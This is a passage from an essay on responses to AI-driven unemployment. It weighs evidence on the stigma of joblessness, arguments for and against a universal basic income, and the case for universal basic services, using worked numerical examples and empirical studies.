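Employers penalised long unemployment more heavily in places where jobs were plentiful. Kroft and colleagues suggest that when most people can find work, an employer who sees an eight-month gap suspects that others have already interviewed the applicant and found something wrong. When jobs are scarce, the employer can infer less from the gap. A displaced worker may therefore face more suspicion if automation cuts jobs only at her firm than if it cuts them across the whole city, although she would have more vacancies to apply for.

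Other experiments have produced mixed results. Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016), in *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications*, studied applications from experienced, college-educated women for administrative jobs and found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work. Applicants aged 50 or over received fewer callbacks, and so did those who had taken a low-level job in the meantime. The last finding is evidence against the advice to accept any available job, since a bookkeeper who works in a shop while she looks for another office post may reduce her chances of getting one. In a presentation of the same research, Farber and colleagues list two other American studies, one that found a penalty in the first six months and one that found none. The penalty probably depends on the applicant's age and occupation. All these experiments stop at the callback, so they do not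 measure who gets hired.

### Self-blame

Ofer Sharone interviewed 57 unemployed white-collar workers around San Francisco in 2005 and 48 around Tel Aviv in 2006, and followed them over time. He reports in *Why Do Unemployed Americans Blame Themselves While Israelis Blame the System?* (2013) that both groups blamed the loss of their jobs on outside causes such as outsourcing or a downturn. But when they could not find new jobs, nearly all of the Israelis blamed a rigid hiring system, while most of the Americans came to feel that something was wrong with themselves. One American said he knew many people were jobless because of the economy, but still could not help wondering what was wrong with him.

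Sharone attributes the difference to how firms hire. Israeli applicants had to get past staffing agencies and testing institutes that screened them for credentials and specific skills, so a rejection did not feel personal. The Americans played what he calls a "chemistry game", in which they felt that their whole personality was being judged. He thinks American individualism does not fully explain the difference, because Israeli officials and job seekers also talked about individual responsibility. The lower American unemployment rate did not explain it either, since the difference persisted in occupations where the two countries' rates were the same.

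About half of the interviewees came from support groups, and all were looking for white-collar work in regions with many technology firms, so the proportions may not hold for other workers. In Fortune's *It's not just the economy* (2014), Sharone describes how the Americans who feared that they were defective often became discouraged and stopped searching, while the Israelis carried on. If that is typical, blaming the unemployed can produce the passivity that the critics complain of.

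German data suggest how much the norm of working hurts people who can't meet it. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a household survey to follow people as they retired between 1984 and 2009. A long-term unemployed person who retires has roughly the same income and free time as before, but is no longer expected to have a job. Employed people were on average as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before, but the long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied. According to a press summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the rise was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, twice the gain that newlyweds report.

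Relief from job applications and rejections could produce a similar rise, so the result does not show that less shame caused it. But other findings support the norm explanation. Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain among men than among women, which would make sense if people expect men more than women to have jobs. They also cite British research that found a smaller gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in regions with high unemployment, where being out of work is more common.

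This matters for unconditional provision because a UBI would end the official requirement to look for work but not the social expectation to do so. A displaced worker of 45 would have an income but, unlike a pensioner, no socially accepted reason for not working. Expectations might change if automation became widespread, but so far people who fear it seem only slightly less attached to work. In a survey of how much of their wage people would need in order to stop working, *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that those who thought AI more likely to automate their jobs would accept two to four percentage points less for each standard deviation of perceived threat.

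### Whom the public wants to help

Voters are generally more willing to help workers whom they consider less responsible for their unemployment, as Werfel, Witko and Heinrich note in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology* (2022). *Automation versus openness*, a Spanish study, described hypothetical workers to respondents and randomly varied why the workers had lost their jobs. Respondents did not consider those who had lost them to automation more deserving of government payments than those who had lost them to globalisation. This suggests that pointing to automation will not by itself win more support for redistribution. It does not mean that people blame workers replaced by machines, since both causes are beyond a worker's control.

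Diessner, Hope and colleagues (2026) also found, in experiments with a representative sample of 3,916 Americans, that people were less willing to give welfare assistance to those with a university education than to those without one. If AI mainly displaces graduates, the public may be less sympathetic to their claims for support than it was to those of factory workers.

Americans also prefer some forms of help to others. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports CSAIP's survey on 79 economic policies. CSAIP is a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side. Of the 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training were significantly more popular than those on income support, the category that includes a UBI.

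A 2026 poll of working-class voters supports the same conclusion. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 84% favoured free training or education for all workers displaced by AI. The least popular proposal, supported by 69%, was to tax large companies that replace workers with AI to pay for a fund for the unemployed. Even that fund would be for people who had lost work, whereas a UBI would also go to those who had never looked for any. Mead's prediction about voters therefore looks sounder than his account of why people are unemployed. Voters will pay a good deal to help displaced workers, but they most favour help that leads back to a job.

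## The case for a universal basic income

If voters most favour help that leads back to a job, supporters of a UBI have a difficult case to make. Giving the payment even to surgeons and bankers is less wasteful than it looks, because their taxes help fund it.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose every adult receives $12,000 a year, and a flat 30% tax on all other income pays for it. Someone who earns $20,000 gains $6,000 overall, while someone who earns $80,000 loses $12,000. The break-even income is $40,000, where the 30% tax equals the $12,000 payment.

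| Earnings | Tax at 30% | UBI | Gain or loss | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 | $68,000 |

The tax would cover the payments only if the average adult had an income of $40,000, and it would leave nothing for schools or roads.

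A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, can produce the same final incomes as a universal basic income with far smaller payments. For example, the government could set a threshold of $40,000, pay people below it 30% of the shortfall, and tax people above it 30% of the excess. Someone earning $20,000 is $20,000 below the threshold and receives $6,000. Someone earning $80,000 is $40,000 above it and pays $12,000. Under either design, people keep 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn. If a means-tested benefit instead shrinks by a dollar for every dollar earned, someone who takes a part-time job paying $5,000 loses $5,000 in benefits and has no more income than before.

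A UBI and a negative income tax differ in timing. A woman who earns $40,000 by the end of June and then loses her job breaks even over the whole year under both. But a UBI pays her $1,000 a month from July, while a negative income tax settled once a year pays her nothing until the year is over. Tax offices that track earnings monthly could shorten the delay. The designs may also differ in who gets the money, since a UBI goes to individuals and governments often assess low incomes by household. Objections to paying people who choose not to work apply to both.

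### Which arguments need automation

An essay that BIEN published in June 2026 claims that the strongest case for a basic income "never needed a prediction that paid work would vanish". (Articles on BIEN's site do not necessarily express the network's position.) Whether the essay is right depends on which argument for a basic income is meant, and supporters often fail to distinguish between several of them.

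One argument is that people with a secure income can refuse bad work or leave an abusive partner. This argument doesn't depend on automation, but it does require a large enough payment. In 2025 the US government's poverty guideline was $15,650 a year for a person living alone and $21,150 for a couple. With a UBI of $12,000 a year each, two people who share a home could just about live without a job, but a person living alone could not. The payment would still make it easier for that person to turn down a bad job for a few months and look for a better one.

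Supporters also say that a UBI recognises unpaid care, an argument that does not depend on automation. In a couple where one partner earns $80,000 and the other looks after the children, the earner loses $12,000 and the carer gains $12,000. The household is no richer, but the carer has money of her own. "Recognition" may be too strong a word, though, because a partner who did no care work would receive the same amount.

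Another argument for a UBI is that some people never claim the means-tested benefits they qualify for, because the forms are hard or because they are ashamed. Recent British government estimates suggest that about a third of pensioners entitled to Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up, do not receive it. Because everyone would receive a UBI, recipients would not have to prove need and would not stand out for receiving it. The tax office would still have to check incomes, but no official would have to judge whether a claimant was really looking for work. This argument does not depend on automation either.

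Another argument for a basic income is based on wealth that nobody alive created. Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belongs to everyone, so landowners owe everyone else a ground rent. Others have extended the idea to inherited knowledge. The economist Herbert Simon thought in 2000 that Americans could claim to have earned perhaps a fifth of their income, and that the rest came from living in a very productive society. BIEN's essay applies this argument to AI, which depends on public research, publicly educated workers and "a vast archive of human culture". The claim to a share doesn't depend on AI, though AI may increase the amount to share.

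Of the arguments for a basic income, only the insurance argument depends on automation, and a serious risk of automation is enough to support it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, told Semafor that Americans need an "insurance policy" in case AI companies succeed in replacing human labour. His AI Dividend would start direct payments automatically when economic conditions met set triggers. In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, the economist Ioana Marinescu gives a reason to commit to such a policy early. Nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI, but once the winners know who they are, they may ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

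But insurance normally pays the people who suffer the loss. In the invented town of 1,000 adults, paying $12,000 a year to each of the 50 unemployed people would cost $600,000, while paying it to everyone as a UBI would cost $12 million before taxes recovered some of it. BIEN's essay counters, fairly persuasively, that officials cannot tell who has suffered the loss. A freelance designer may lose contracts without appearing unemployed, and a law graduate may never get a first job, so neither could prove that AI was to blame. Marinescu adds that unemployment insurance depends on past work, so it can miss young people who have hardly worked.

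A UBI also gives anyone with a decent salary little protection against lost income. Under the example's tax, an accountant earning $50,000 has $47,000 a year after tax and UBI, but only $12,000 if she loses her job.

BIEN's essay describes a scheme in which two nonprofits send $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. Its initial funding of about $300,000 covers 25 people. The organisers hope that profitable AI companies will donate more, but the essay objects that this would make the payments charity from the firms causing the disruption.

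### Real freedom and the value of a job

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, one of BIEN's founders, developed the argument from freedom most fully in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). People are formally free when nobody coerces them or takes what is theirs. Real freedom also requires the means to do what they might want to do. No law stops a hotel cleaner from opening a bakery, but without savings she cannot buy an oven or support herself until the bakery makes money.

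Van Parijs thinks a just society protects everyone's formal freedom and then gives as much real freedom as possible to those who have the least. He concludes that such a society should pay the highest UBI it can sustain. He chooses cash because people want different things, and he rejects a work requirement because it would favour people who want a high income over people who would rather have free time. The highest sustainable payment may be too low to live on, particularly in a poor country.

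Van Parijs starts from the idea that everyone has an equal claim to external assets such as land and inherited wealth, not from a general right of society to take what people earn. Taxes on gifts and inheritances would pay for only a small UBI, so he counts jobs as another such asset. When jobs are scarce, people who hold one enjoy an advantage that others want and cannot get.

Imagine again that 100 people want work and there are 90 jobs. Each job pays $30,000, and all 100 people would do it for $20,000, but a minimum wage or employers' fear of shirking stops the ten people without jobs from getting hired by offering to work for less. Each worker therefore receives $10,000 more than they would accept, which economists call an employment rent.

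The jobs could be shared equally by giving each person nine-tenths of a tradable work permit and requiring a whole permit to work. If a whole permit costs $10,000, the 90 workers each pay $1,000 for the missing tenth, and the other ten people sell their nine-tenths for $9,000 each. A tax of $10,000 on every job, with a payment of $9,000 to all 100 people, has the same result. Everyone gains $9,000, since the workers keep $29,000 and would have accepted as little as $20,000.

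This argument grows stronger as automation makes jobs scarcer, but only up to a point. If just 50 jobs were left, the rent on each would have to reach $18,000 to fund the same payment of $9,000. If there were no jobs, there would be no rents to share, and the owners of the machines would have to pay instead.

How easily a rent can be shared also depends on why it exists. In the shirking model, employers paid $16,200 a year to deter idling, although people would have taken a job for $12,000. If the government taxed away that $4,200 rent, workers would lose nothing by being dismissed. Employers would then have to raise pay or cut jobs until dismissal was costly again. Rents that come from a minimum wage or a strong union are easier to share.

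### The reciprocity objection

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. His theory favours the least advantaged, who could include surfers because they have no income, so he suggested counting leisure as a benefit. Someone who could work eight hours a day and chooses not to has eight extra hours of leisure, which Rawls would treat as equal in value to what the worst-off workers receive. The surfer is then no worse off than those workers, so he has no claim on them.

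In 1986, the social theorist Jon Elster objected to an early proposal by Van Parijs and Robert van der Veen because he thought it unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labour of others. He called the proposal "a recipe for exploitation of the industrious by the lazy" and expected most workers to agree.

The political theorist Stuart White gave the objection its most careful form in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). He argues that people who willingly share in what a society produces owe it a reasonable contribution in return, if they are able to make one. One can accept this without believing that work is noble or idleness sinful. If a nurse earns $80,000 and her equally able brother surfs, she loses $12,000 under the example's tax and he gains $12,000. She works nearly eight weeks of the year to support a man who could have supported himself. She might prefer surfing too, but if everyone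 made his choice there would be nothing to share. The arrangement would be unfair to her even if few people lived like her brother.

Van Parijs can reply that the brother is only drawing on assets that belong to everyone. In response, the Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar imagines that ten of the 100 people in the permit example want to surf and would refuse any job. There are then enough jobs for everyone who wants one, but the 90 workers would still have to buy the surfers' permits, so they would be better off if the surfers did not exist. A payment to everyone cannot avoid this, because it treats people who do not want work the same as people who cannot find it.

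### Replies to the objection

Many people without paid jobs raise children or look after sick parents, and White counts such care as a contribution. But then reciprocity seems to support a "participation income" rather than a universal one. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed this policy in the 1990s. It would pay people who work, study, care for others, volunteer or are looking for a job, as well as those unable to work, but not the surfer.

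The weakness of a participation income is that officials must check who contributes. Suppose that 1,000 people have no paid job, of whom 960 contribute in some other way and 40 surf instead. If officials correctly refuse 90% of the surfers and wrongly refuse 5% of the contributors, they will turn away 36 surfers and 48 contributors. When contributors greatly outnumber surfers, even a fairly accurate test can exclude more contributors than surfers. This is a better defence of unconditional payment than the claim that everyone contributes, although it would fail if a UBI led many more people to stop contributing.

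The reply from inherited wealth is that people should reciprocate for what others produce, but nobody now alive produced the land or the discoveries of the past, so the surfer may take his share of these without exploiting anyone. This seems right, but it does not justify any particular tax rate on wages, such as 30%. Part of a nurse's pay surely reflects her own effort, and nobody knows how to separate that part from what she owes to earlier generations. The argument also gives no reason to pay people monthly rather than give them one large sum at 18.

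A third reply rests on the words "if they are able". When there are 90 jobs for 100 people, at least ten cannot contribute through paid work, however willing they are. Rawls assumed that jobs were not scarce. When they are, reciprocity can require people to be ready to work, to share the available jobs or to do useful unpaid work, but not that all of them be employed. White also thinks people have a full duty to contribute only where the economy offers them fair opportunities and rewards.

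Automation matters more to the dispute over reciprocity than to most of the arguments for a UBI. While machines do a tenth of the work that people used to do, the nurse is still paying her brother, and he could still relieve her by taking a shift. If machines did nearly everything, most of the money would come from people who own machines, many of whom would not be working either. Anyone who objected to the surfer's income would then have to object to the shareholder's as well. At present levels of employment, though, the objection still mostly holds. It is a reason not to pay people who refuse to contribute, and the best answer to it is the practical one, that trying to exclude them would mean wrongly refusing some people who do contribute.

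### Equal payments and unequal needs

A UBI pays the same amount to people whose needs differ. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need $9,000 a year for equipment and help that others don't. If a UBI of $12,000 replaced disability benefits worth $21,000, she would lose $9,000, even though the policy was meant to give her security. Rent causes a similar problem. A payment of $1,000 a month would leave $500 for a tenant whose rent is $500, but would fall $500 short for one whose rent is $1,500.

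Supporters can keep disability benefits and pay a UBI alongside them. Van Parijs does this in his theory, where extra help for disabled people takes priority over the UBI. He would continue that help until not everyone would prefer another person's abilities and resources to the disabled person's. This is a modest standard, because a single person with unusual tastes could satisfy it.

Help with high rents is hard to fit into a simple system. A housing supplement needs an office to check rents and incomes, which brings back the forms that a UBI was supposed to abolish. Without a supplement, tenants who cannot afford expensive cities have to move, which may be reasonable for a student but is much less so for someone whose mother lives nearby and needs care. Where builders cannot add homes, landlords may also take part of the UBI by raising rents. So a UBI can simplify support for people with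 ordinary needs, but it cannot replace the whole benefit system without making some of the worst-off people poorer.

### Low pay and public services

Some critics on the left fear that a UBI would subsidise employers who pay badly. They can point to the English village of Speenhamland, where in 1795 magistrates began topping up labourers' wages in line with the price of bread. Critics at the time complained that farmers cut wages because the parish made up the difference.

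A UBI gives workers more reason to resist pay cuts than such a top-up does. If the government brings everyone's income up to $20,000, an employer can cut a worker's pay from $15,000 to $12,000 without making her any poorer, so she has no reason to resist. Under a UBI with a 30% tax, the same cut costs her $2,100. The UBI also gives her something to live on while she looks for a better job.

Even so, a UBI could lower pay in some jobs. Van Parijs expects people to accept less for work they enjoy or learn from, such as acting or an apprenticeship, and to demand more for dull or dirty work. Most people would consider that an improvement. The danger is greater when a UBI replaces unemployment benefits. In the shirking model, this change let employers pay much less. The left-wing objection is therefore sound if a UBI replaces other support, but weak if people receive it in addition to that support.

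The same distinction matters for services. In 2006 the American libertarian Charles Murray proposed giving every adult $10,000 a year and abolishing the country's other transfer programmes, including public pensions and health insurance for the elderly. BIEN's members voted in 2016 to oppose any replacement of services or benefits that leaves vulnerable people worse off. Mureithi (2026) likewise writes in *AI, the Future of Work* that a basic income is no substitute for good public services, education or worker protections. But supporters cannot guarantee what a future government would do. A treasury that spends heavily on a UBI will look for savings elsewhere, and voters who receive cash may defend clinics less strongly.

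### Who has supported it, and in what form

The politicians and executives who endorsed a UBI in 2026 mostly supported something vaguer or narrower than the policy in the example. Elon Musk, who runs the robot and car maker Tesla, went furthest. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes his post from April 2026, in which he called a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added it would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would produce far more goods and services than the extra money could buy.

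Musk named no amount. His claim about inflation could hold if output grew faster than spending, but people could still face rising prices for things that robots cannot make more of, such as land in a popular city. The claim also does not justify paying a high income before the extra goods exist. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a UBI advocate, grants that the prediction is possible but calls it "wishful thinking". Musk himself has warned that a high universal income might bring social unrest and a deeper crisis of meaning (Fortune, 2026).

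Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a UBI could be necessary if AI displaces many workers and permanently reduces the demand for labour. Some headlines left out these conditions. Governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes of long-term support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", which is less than everyone, although he names a UBI as one way to provide it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, once a prominent supporter of cash payments, now puts more weight on shared ownership.

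The company's own proposals are more cautious still. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* plans for three levels of disruption. With unemployment around 5%, it recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance, and at 10% it prioritizes larger unemployment insurance. It raises basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, alongside public wealth funds and shared equity, and Anthropic is "less certain" about the right answers at that level. AI companies have an interest in appearing to have a plan for the people they may displace. However, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, which would give its support practical effect if governments accepted.

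Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land" industries that disappear. As Rogelberg reports, he suggested "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong learning so that people could retrain. A payment only for workers in declining industries would be a transition benefit rather than a UBI, which everyone would receive.

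German politicians have been warier, though two leading conservatives have not ruled out the idea. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger raised a UBI in March 2026 as part of the response to AI job losses. He added that people need purposeful activity and would go mad if they stayed at home watching videos, according to osna.fm's *Germany’s Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses*. By October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept, Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reports. He also wanted to tax AI revenue, but would use the money for retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

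Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more guarded when a journalist asked him about a basic income at a government digital summit on 2 November. He said he had always been reserved on the subject and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years. His answer was weaker than the hint of sympathy reported in the headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). His party still officially opposes a basic income.

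## The case for universal basic services

A UBI of $1,000 a month does not cover a rent of $1,500. Supporters of universal basic services (UBS) would provide the home itself, along with other essentials that people now buy. University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity coined the term in 2017, and its director presented the idea as an answer to automation. In *Forget a basic income*, Moore (2017) raised the prospect of mass unemployment and called a UBI an extremely expensive way to meet core needs. The economist Jonathan Portes was more cautious in the institute's report. British employment was high at the time, and he thought automation might instead be pushing people from one insecure, low-paid job to another.

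### What the 2017 proposal offered

Of the seven services on their list, Portes and colleagues costed the four that Britain would have to add:

| Service | What people would get | Who would get it | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.5 million new social homes with no rent, council tax or utility bills | Households in need, mostly from the poorest fifth | £13.0bn |
| Food | Seven meals a week per person | The 2.2 million households that struggle to afford food | £4.0bn |
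| Transport | Free local buses | Everyone | £5.2bn |
| Communications | A basic phone, home internet and the TV licence | Everyone | £19.9bn |

The total is £42.16 billion, or 2.3% of GDP. Nearly half is for communications, which is probably the least urgent of the four.

The housing figure depends heavily on the interest rate. At £189,000 each, the homes would cost £283.5 billion to build. Portes and colleagues assumed the government would borrow this for 30 years at 1.8%, so repayments would be £12.3 billion a year. Tax relief and utilities for new and existing social tenants add £4.9 billion, and lower housing benefit payments save £4.2 billion. But for most of 2025 the British government paid more than 5% on 30-year debt. At 5%, the same loan would cost £18.4 billion a year, and the whole package about £48 billion, even if building costs had not risen since 2017.

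The transport figure is also rough. Free bus passes for older and disabled people in England cost about £116 each per year, and the £5.2 billion is the cost of giving everybody else a pass at the same rate. That would pay for more journeys, but not for new routes in places without buses.

According to the report, a single person who used all four services would gain £126 a week, whereas the same budget would pay for a UBI of only £12.47. The RSA, a British charity that favours a basic income, replied that only the 1.5 million households with a free home could gain that much. Someone without a free home would gain £39, or £18 if they also did not use buses, or about £5 if they did not use the meals either.

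The comparison with a UBI is misleading because the housing and food go to selected households while the UBI goes to everyone. The meals cost about £15 per person a week including overheads, and the report values them at £12.96. If the government gave the same people £15 in cash instead, they would be slightly better off. Most of the apparent advantage of services therefore comes from targeting, which a government could also do with cash.

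To pay for the package, Portes and colleagues would lower the income at which people start to pay income tax from £11,500 to £4,300. They calculate that the poorest 30% of households would gain 13% of their income on average, and that the rest would lose about 2%. But some low-paid people would lose as well. A single worker on £15,000 would pay £1,440 more in tax, or £27.69 a week, while the free buses, phone and internet would be worth £26.63 a week to her if she used them, according to the report.

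Free essentials also lower the wage a person needs to live on. A clerk who could not live on $3 an hour might manage if her housing and bus fares were free. The 2017 report presents this as an advantage because people who used the services could be better off even if basic pay fell by up to 30%, though critics of low-paying employers may object.

### Why money might not be enough

The economist Ian Gough and the campaigners Anna Coote and Andrew Percy, who had worked on the 2017 report, later made a broader case for the idea. In *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020), Coote and Percy propose improving existing services and extending them to care, housing, transport and digital information. The state would guarantee access but would not always run the services itself, and users would have more control over them. Coote and Percy support a right to a minimum income but reject a UBI.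 They use "basic" to mean sufficient rather than minimal, as the Citizen's Income Trust's *Review article* explains.

Gough's article *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020) starts from a theory of human needs. He and the philosopher Len Doyal hold that everyone needs health, autonomy and the ability to take part in society, and suffers serious harm without them. To meet these needs, people require things such as food, shelter, education and care. These things cannot replace one another, since more education does not help someone who is hungry. Needs can also be fully met, and beyond a certain point more food or floor space adds nothing to a person's health or autonomy. Gough concludes that a society should bring everyone up to a decent threshold for each need.

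This theory of what people must have does not by itself show that the state should provide services, because a person who needs food and schooling could buy both with enough money. Supporters of universal basic services (UBS) still have to explain why cash would fail to get people what they need.

Pooling risk is a good reason to provide some services directly instead of giving people cash. Suppose 20 of 100 people will each need $50,000 of care in old age, and nobody knows which 20. If each of the 100 receives $10,000, those who need care are $40,000 short, while the other 80 have money for care they will never use. The same $1 million in a common fund would pay for all the care. People could buy private insurance instead, but insurers avoid customers who seem likely to claim, and many healthy people put off buying it. The argument is much weaker for food, which everyone needs every day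 in fairly similar amounts.

Another reason for universal basic services is that a government buying for millions of people can bargain for a lower price. This could help with broadband, where one network is cheaper than two but a private owner without competitors can overcharge. The 2017 costing used roughly the prices that individual customers paid for phone and internet packages, so bulk buying could make that part of the proposal cheaper.

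Some things are not for sale to individuals. Lombardozzi and Pitts, in *Social Form, Social Reproduction and Social Policy*, quote the economist Diane Coyle, who calls a basic income "an individual solution to collective problems" and points out that she could not use the money to mend the roads or ensure there were good schools.

Public services reduce inequality, but that is not a reason to prefer them to a UBI. Gough cites figures for 27 mostly rich countries in the late 2000s, where public services were worth 76% of after-tax income to the poorest fifth and 14% to the richest. If people in the poorest fifth had after-tax incomes of $10,000 and those in the richest fifth had $55,000, both groups would receive services worth about $7,500 per person. Giving everyone that amount in cash would narrow the gap just as much.

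Supporters also expect services to use fewer resources, since a full bus burns less fuel than 30 cars. Coote (2023) argues in *Universal Basic Services* that collective provision can help meet everyone's needs within ecological limits. Whether a service saves resources depends on what it replaces. Tallinn made public transport free for its residents in 2013. In *The prospects of fare-free public transport* (2017), Cats, Susilo and Reimal found that its use had risen by 14% a year later, but walking had fallen by about 40%, much more than car use had.

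### Ten homes and twelve households

Housing is the clearest case where an equal cash payment can fail. Suppose a town has ten homes for rent and twelve households that want one. The richest household can pay up to $1,600 a month, the next $1,500, and so on down to $500. Landlords can fill all ten homes at $700, the most the tenth household can pay. The two poorest households, which can pay only $600 and $500, sleep on relatives' sofas. Nobody builds an eleventh home, because it would bring in $600 a month and cost $650.

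Every household now receives a grant of $300 a month, and each would rather spend all of it on rent than go without a home. All twelve could afford a home at the old rent, so landlords have more applicants than homes and raise the rent to $1,000, the most the tenth household can now pay. The same two households still have no home, and landlords collect $3,000 of the $3,600 the government pays out each month.

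If builders can add homes at $650 a month, the grant works. The two poorest households can now pay $900 and $800, so building for them is profitable. Builders add two homes, and competition brings the rent down to about $650.

| | Homes | Rent | Households without a home | Public cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | $700 | 2 | $0 |
| Grant of $300, no building | 10 | $1,000 | 2 | $3,600 |
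| Grant of $300, builders add homes | 12 | $650 | 0 | $3,600 |
| No grant, town builds two rent-free homes | 12 | $700, or nothing in the new homes | 0 | $1,300 |

The last row shows the case for UBS at its strongest. The town houses everyone for about a third of the cost of the grant, although the other ten households get nothing. This result depends on the new homes. If the town had taken over the ten existing homes and let them free of charge to the neediest, two households would still have had no home.

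Taxing the rich to pay for the grant would not prevent the rise in rent, because the rent depends on what the tenth and eleventh households can pay, and they are poor enough to gain overall. In practice rents would absorb less than the whole grant, since some people would share a home, move away or spend the money on something else. The economist Gabrielle Fack estimated in 2006 that each extra euro of French housing benefit raised the rents of new claimants by 78 cents. That benefit was tied to housing, so a UBI would probably have a smaller effect. Eriksen and Ross (2015) found that an expansion of American housing vouchers did not raise rents overall, though it raised them for some types of home.

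Bread is different because a bakery that sells 100 loaves a day can bake 120 at almost the same cost per loaf. When people have more to spend, they get more bread, and the price hardly changes. The same is true of clothes and phones, so giving people cash works well for these goods.

### Cash and food parcels compared

Researchers could test these ideas directly in Mexico, where the government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to receive boxes of food, cash of similar value or nothing. In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (2019), Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran report that local food prices fell by about 4% where the boxes arrived, because the deliveries added to the supply. Prices barely rose where people received cash. The differences were much larger in less developed villages, which had fewer links to outside markets and less competition between shops. Food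 boxes there also helped neighbours who bought food, at the expense of those who sold it.

*Testing Paternalism* (2014), an earlier article by Cunha, found that the families who received cash ate about as much food overall as those who received the boxes, and did not spend the money on alcohol or tobacco. The boxes changed which foods people ate, but this made no meaningful difference to their health.

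Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues (2014) describe a randomised experiment in towns in northern Ecuador in *Cash, food, or vouchers?*. For six months, poor households, many of them Colombian refugees, received $40 a month in cash, food vouchers or food. All three groups ate more and better than households that received nothing. Food parcels increased calories the most, and vouchers increased the variety of people's diets the most. But each food parcel cost about $11 to deliver, compared with about $3 for cash or a voucher. Parcels are therefore an expensive way to feed people where shops are well stocked, which counts against the food service in the 2017 proposal.

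The evidence for providing homes is stronger, at least for people who need other help too. Housing First programmes offer homeless people a permanent home without first requiring them to stop drinking or accept treatment. A Canadian trial called At Home/Chez Soi randomly assigned more than 2,000 homeless people with mental illness in five cities to Housing First or to the usual services. Over two years, the Housing First group spent 73% of their time in stable housing, compared with 32% for the other group. Savings on shelters, hospitals and other services offset nearly all of the programme's cost for participants with the greatest needs and about a third for those with moderate needs.

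Most participants in this Housing First trial, however, rented ordinary flats, paid up to 30% of their income towards the rent and had a support team. The programme did not provide rent-free public homes. It also needed vacant flats, so its success does not show that it could house everyone in a city that has none.

Cash can also help some homeless people. In Vancouver, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars and compared them with 65 who did not receive it. Over the next year, the recipients spent 99 fewer days homeless. But the researchers excluded people with severe addiction or mental illness, whom Housing First is designed to help. A deposit and a few months' rent may be enough for someone whose only problem is a lack of money.

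### Choice and scope

In *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*, Guy Standing, an economist who co-founded BIEN, rejects the idea that UBS could replace a basic income. He objects first that free meals for people who struggle to afford food are not universal. He expects them to have the usual drawbacks of means-tested benefits, such as shame and the loss of support when someone takes a job.

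Supporters can reply that "universal" refers to the entitlement. The National Health Service is considered universal even though people receive only the treatments they need. This reply works for health care, but the 2017 housing plan does not meet even that standard. By its own estimate, the new homes would cover only 30% of housing needs in the poorest tenth of the population and 25% in the next tenth. The 2017 report also costed community canteens and food boxes open to everyone, at £21.2 billion a year. Replacing the smaller food service with these would raise the total to about £59 billion.

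Later versions also cost more. Standing cites estimates of £33 billion a year for free childcare before any savings, and £14 billion for free personal care in England. He complains, with some justification, that supporters of UBS subtract expected savings and tax receipts from the cost of childcare but quote the cost of a basic income without subtracting what taxes would recover.

His more fundamental objection is that supporters of UBS claim to know what other people need, while a basic income lets people decide for themselves. Under Germany's care insurance, about three-quarters of beneficiaries choose cash over services, even though the cash is worth less, because it lets relatives or friends look after them at home.

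Gough would let citizens' assemblies decide what to provide, with advice from experts. This protects people from officials, but the majority can still choose a bus pass for someone who wants a bicycle. A better reply to the charge of paternalism is that not all provision in kind is paternalistic. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, list three general reasons for it: people may spend cash unwisely, their choices may affect others, and the state may be able to provide something more cheaply in bulk. Only the first implies that officials know better than the recipient. For example, officials can run buses because a single passenger cannot pay for a route, without judging how she should spend her money.

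The German example also shows that a government can offer both cash and care services. Cash suits a woman whose daughter lives nearby and is willing to care for her, but a woman without relatives needs a care service with room for her.

Standing points out that Britain had lost more than 3,000 bus routes in a decade, including some that mainly served pensioners with free passes. Bus companies said the government paid them too little for those passengers. He has found a real weakness in the case for free travel, because without money for better services, people could have passes but no buses to use them on.

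### Who owns the homes?

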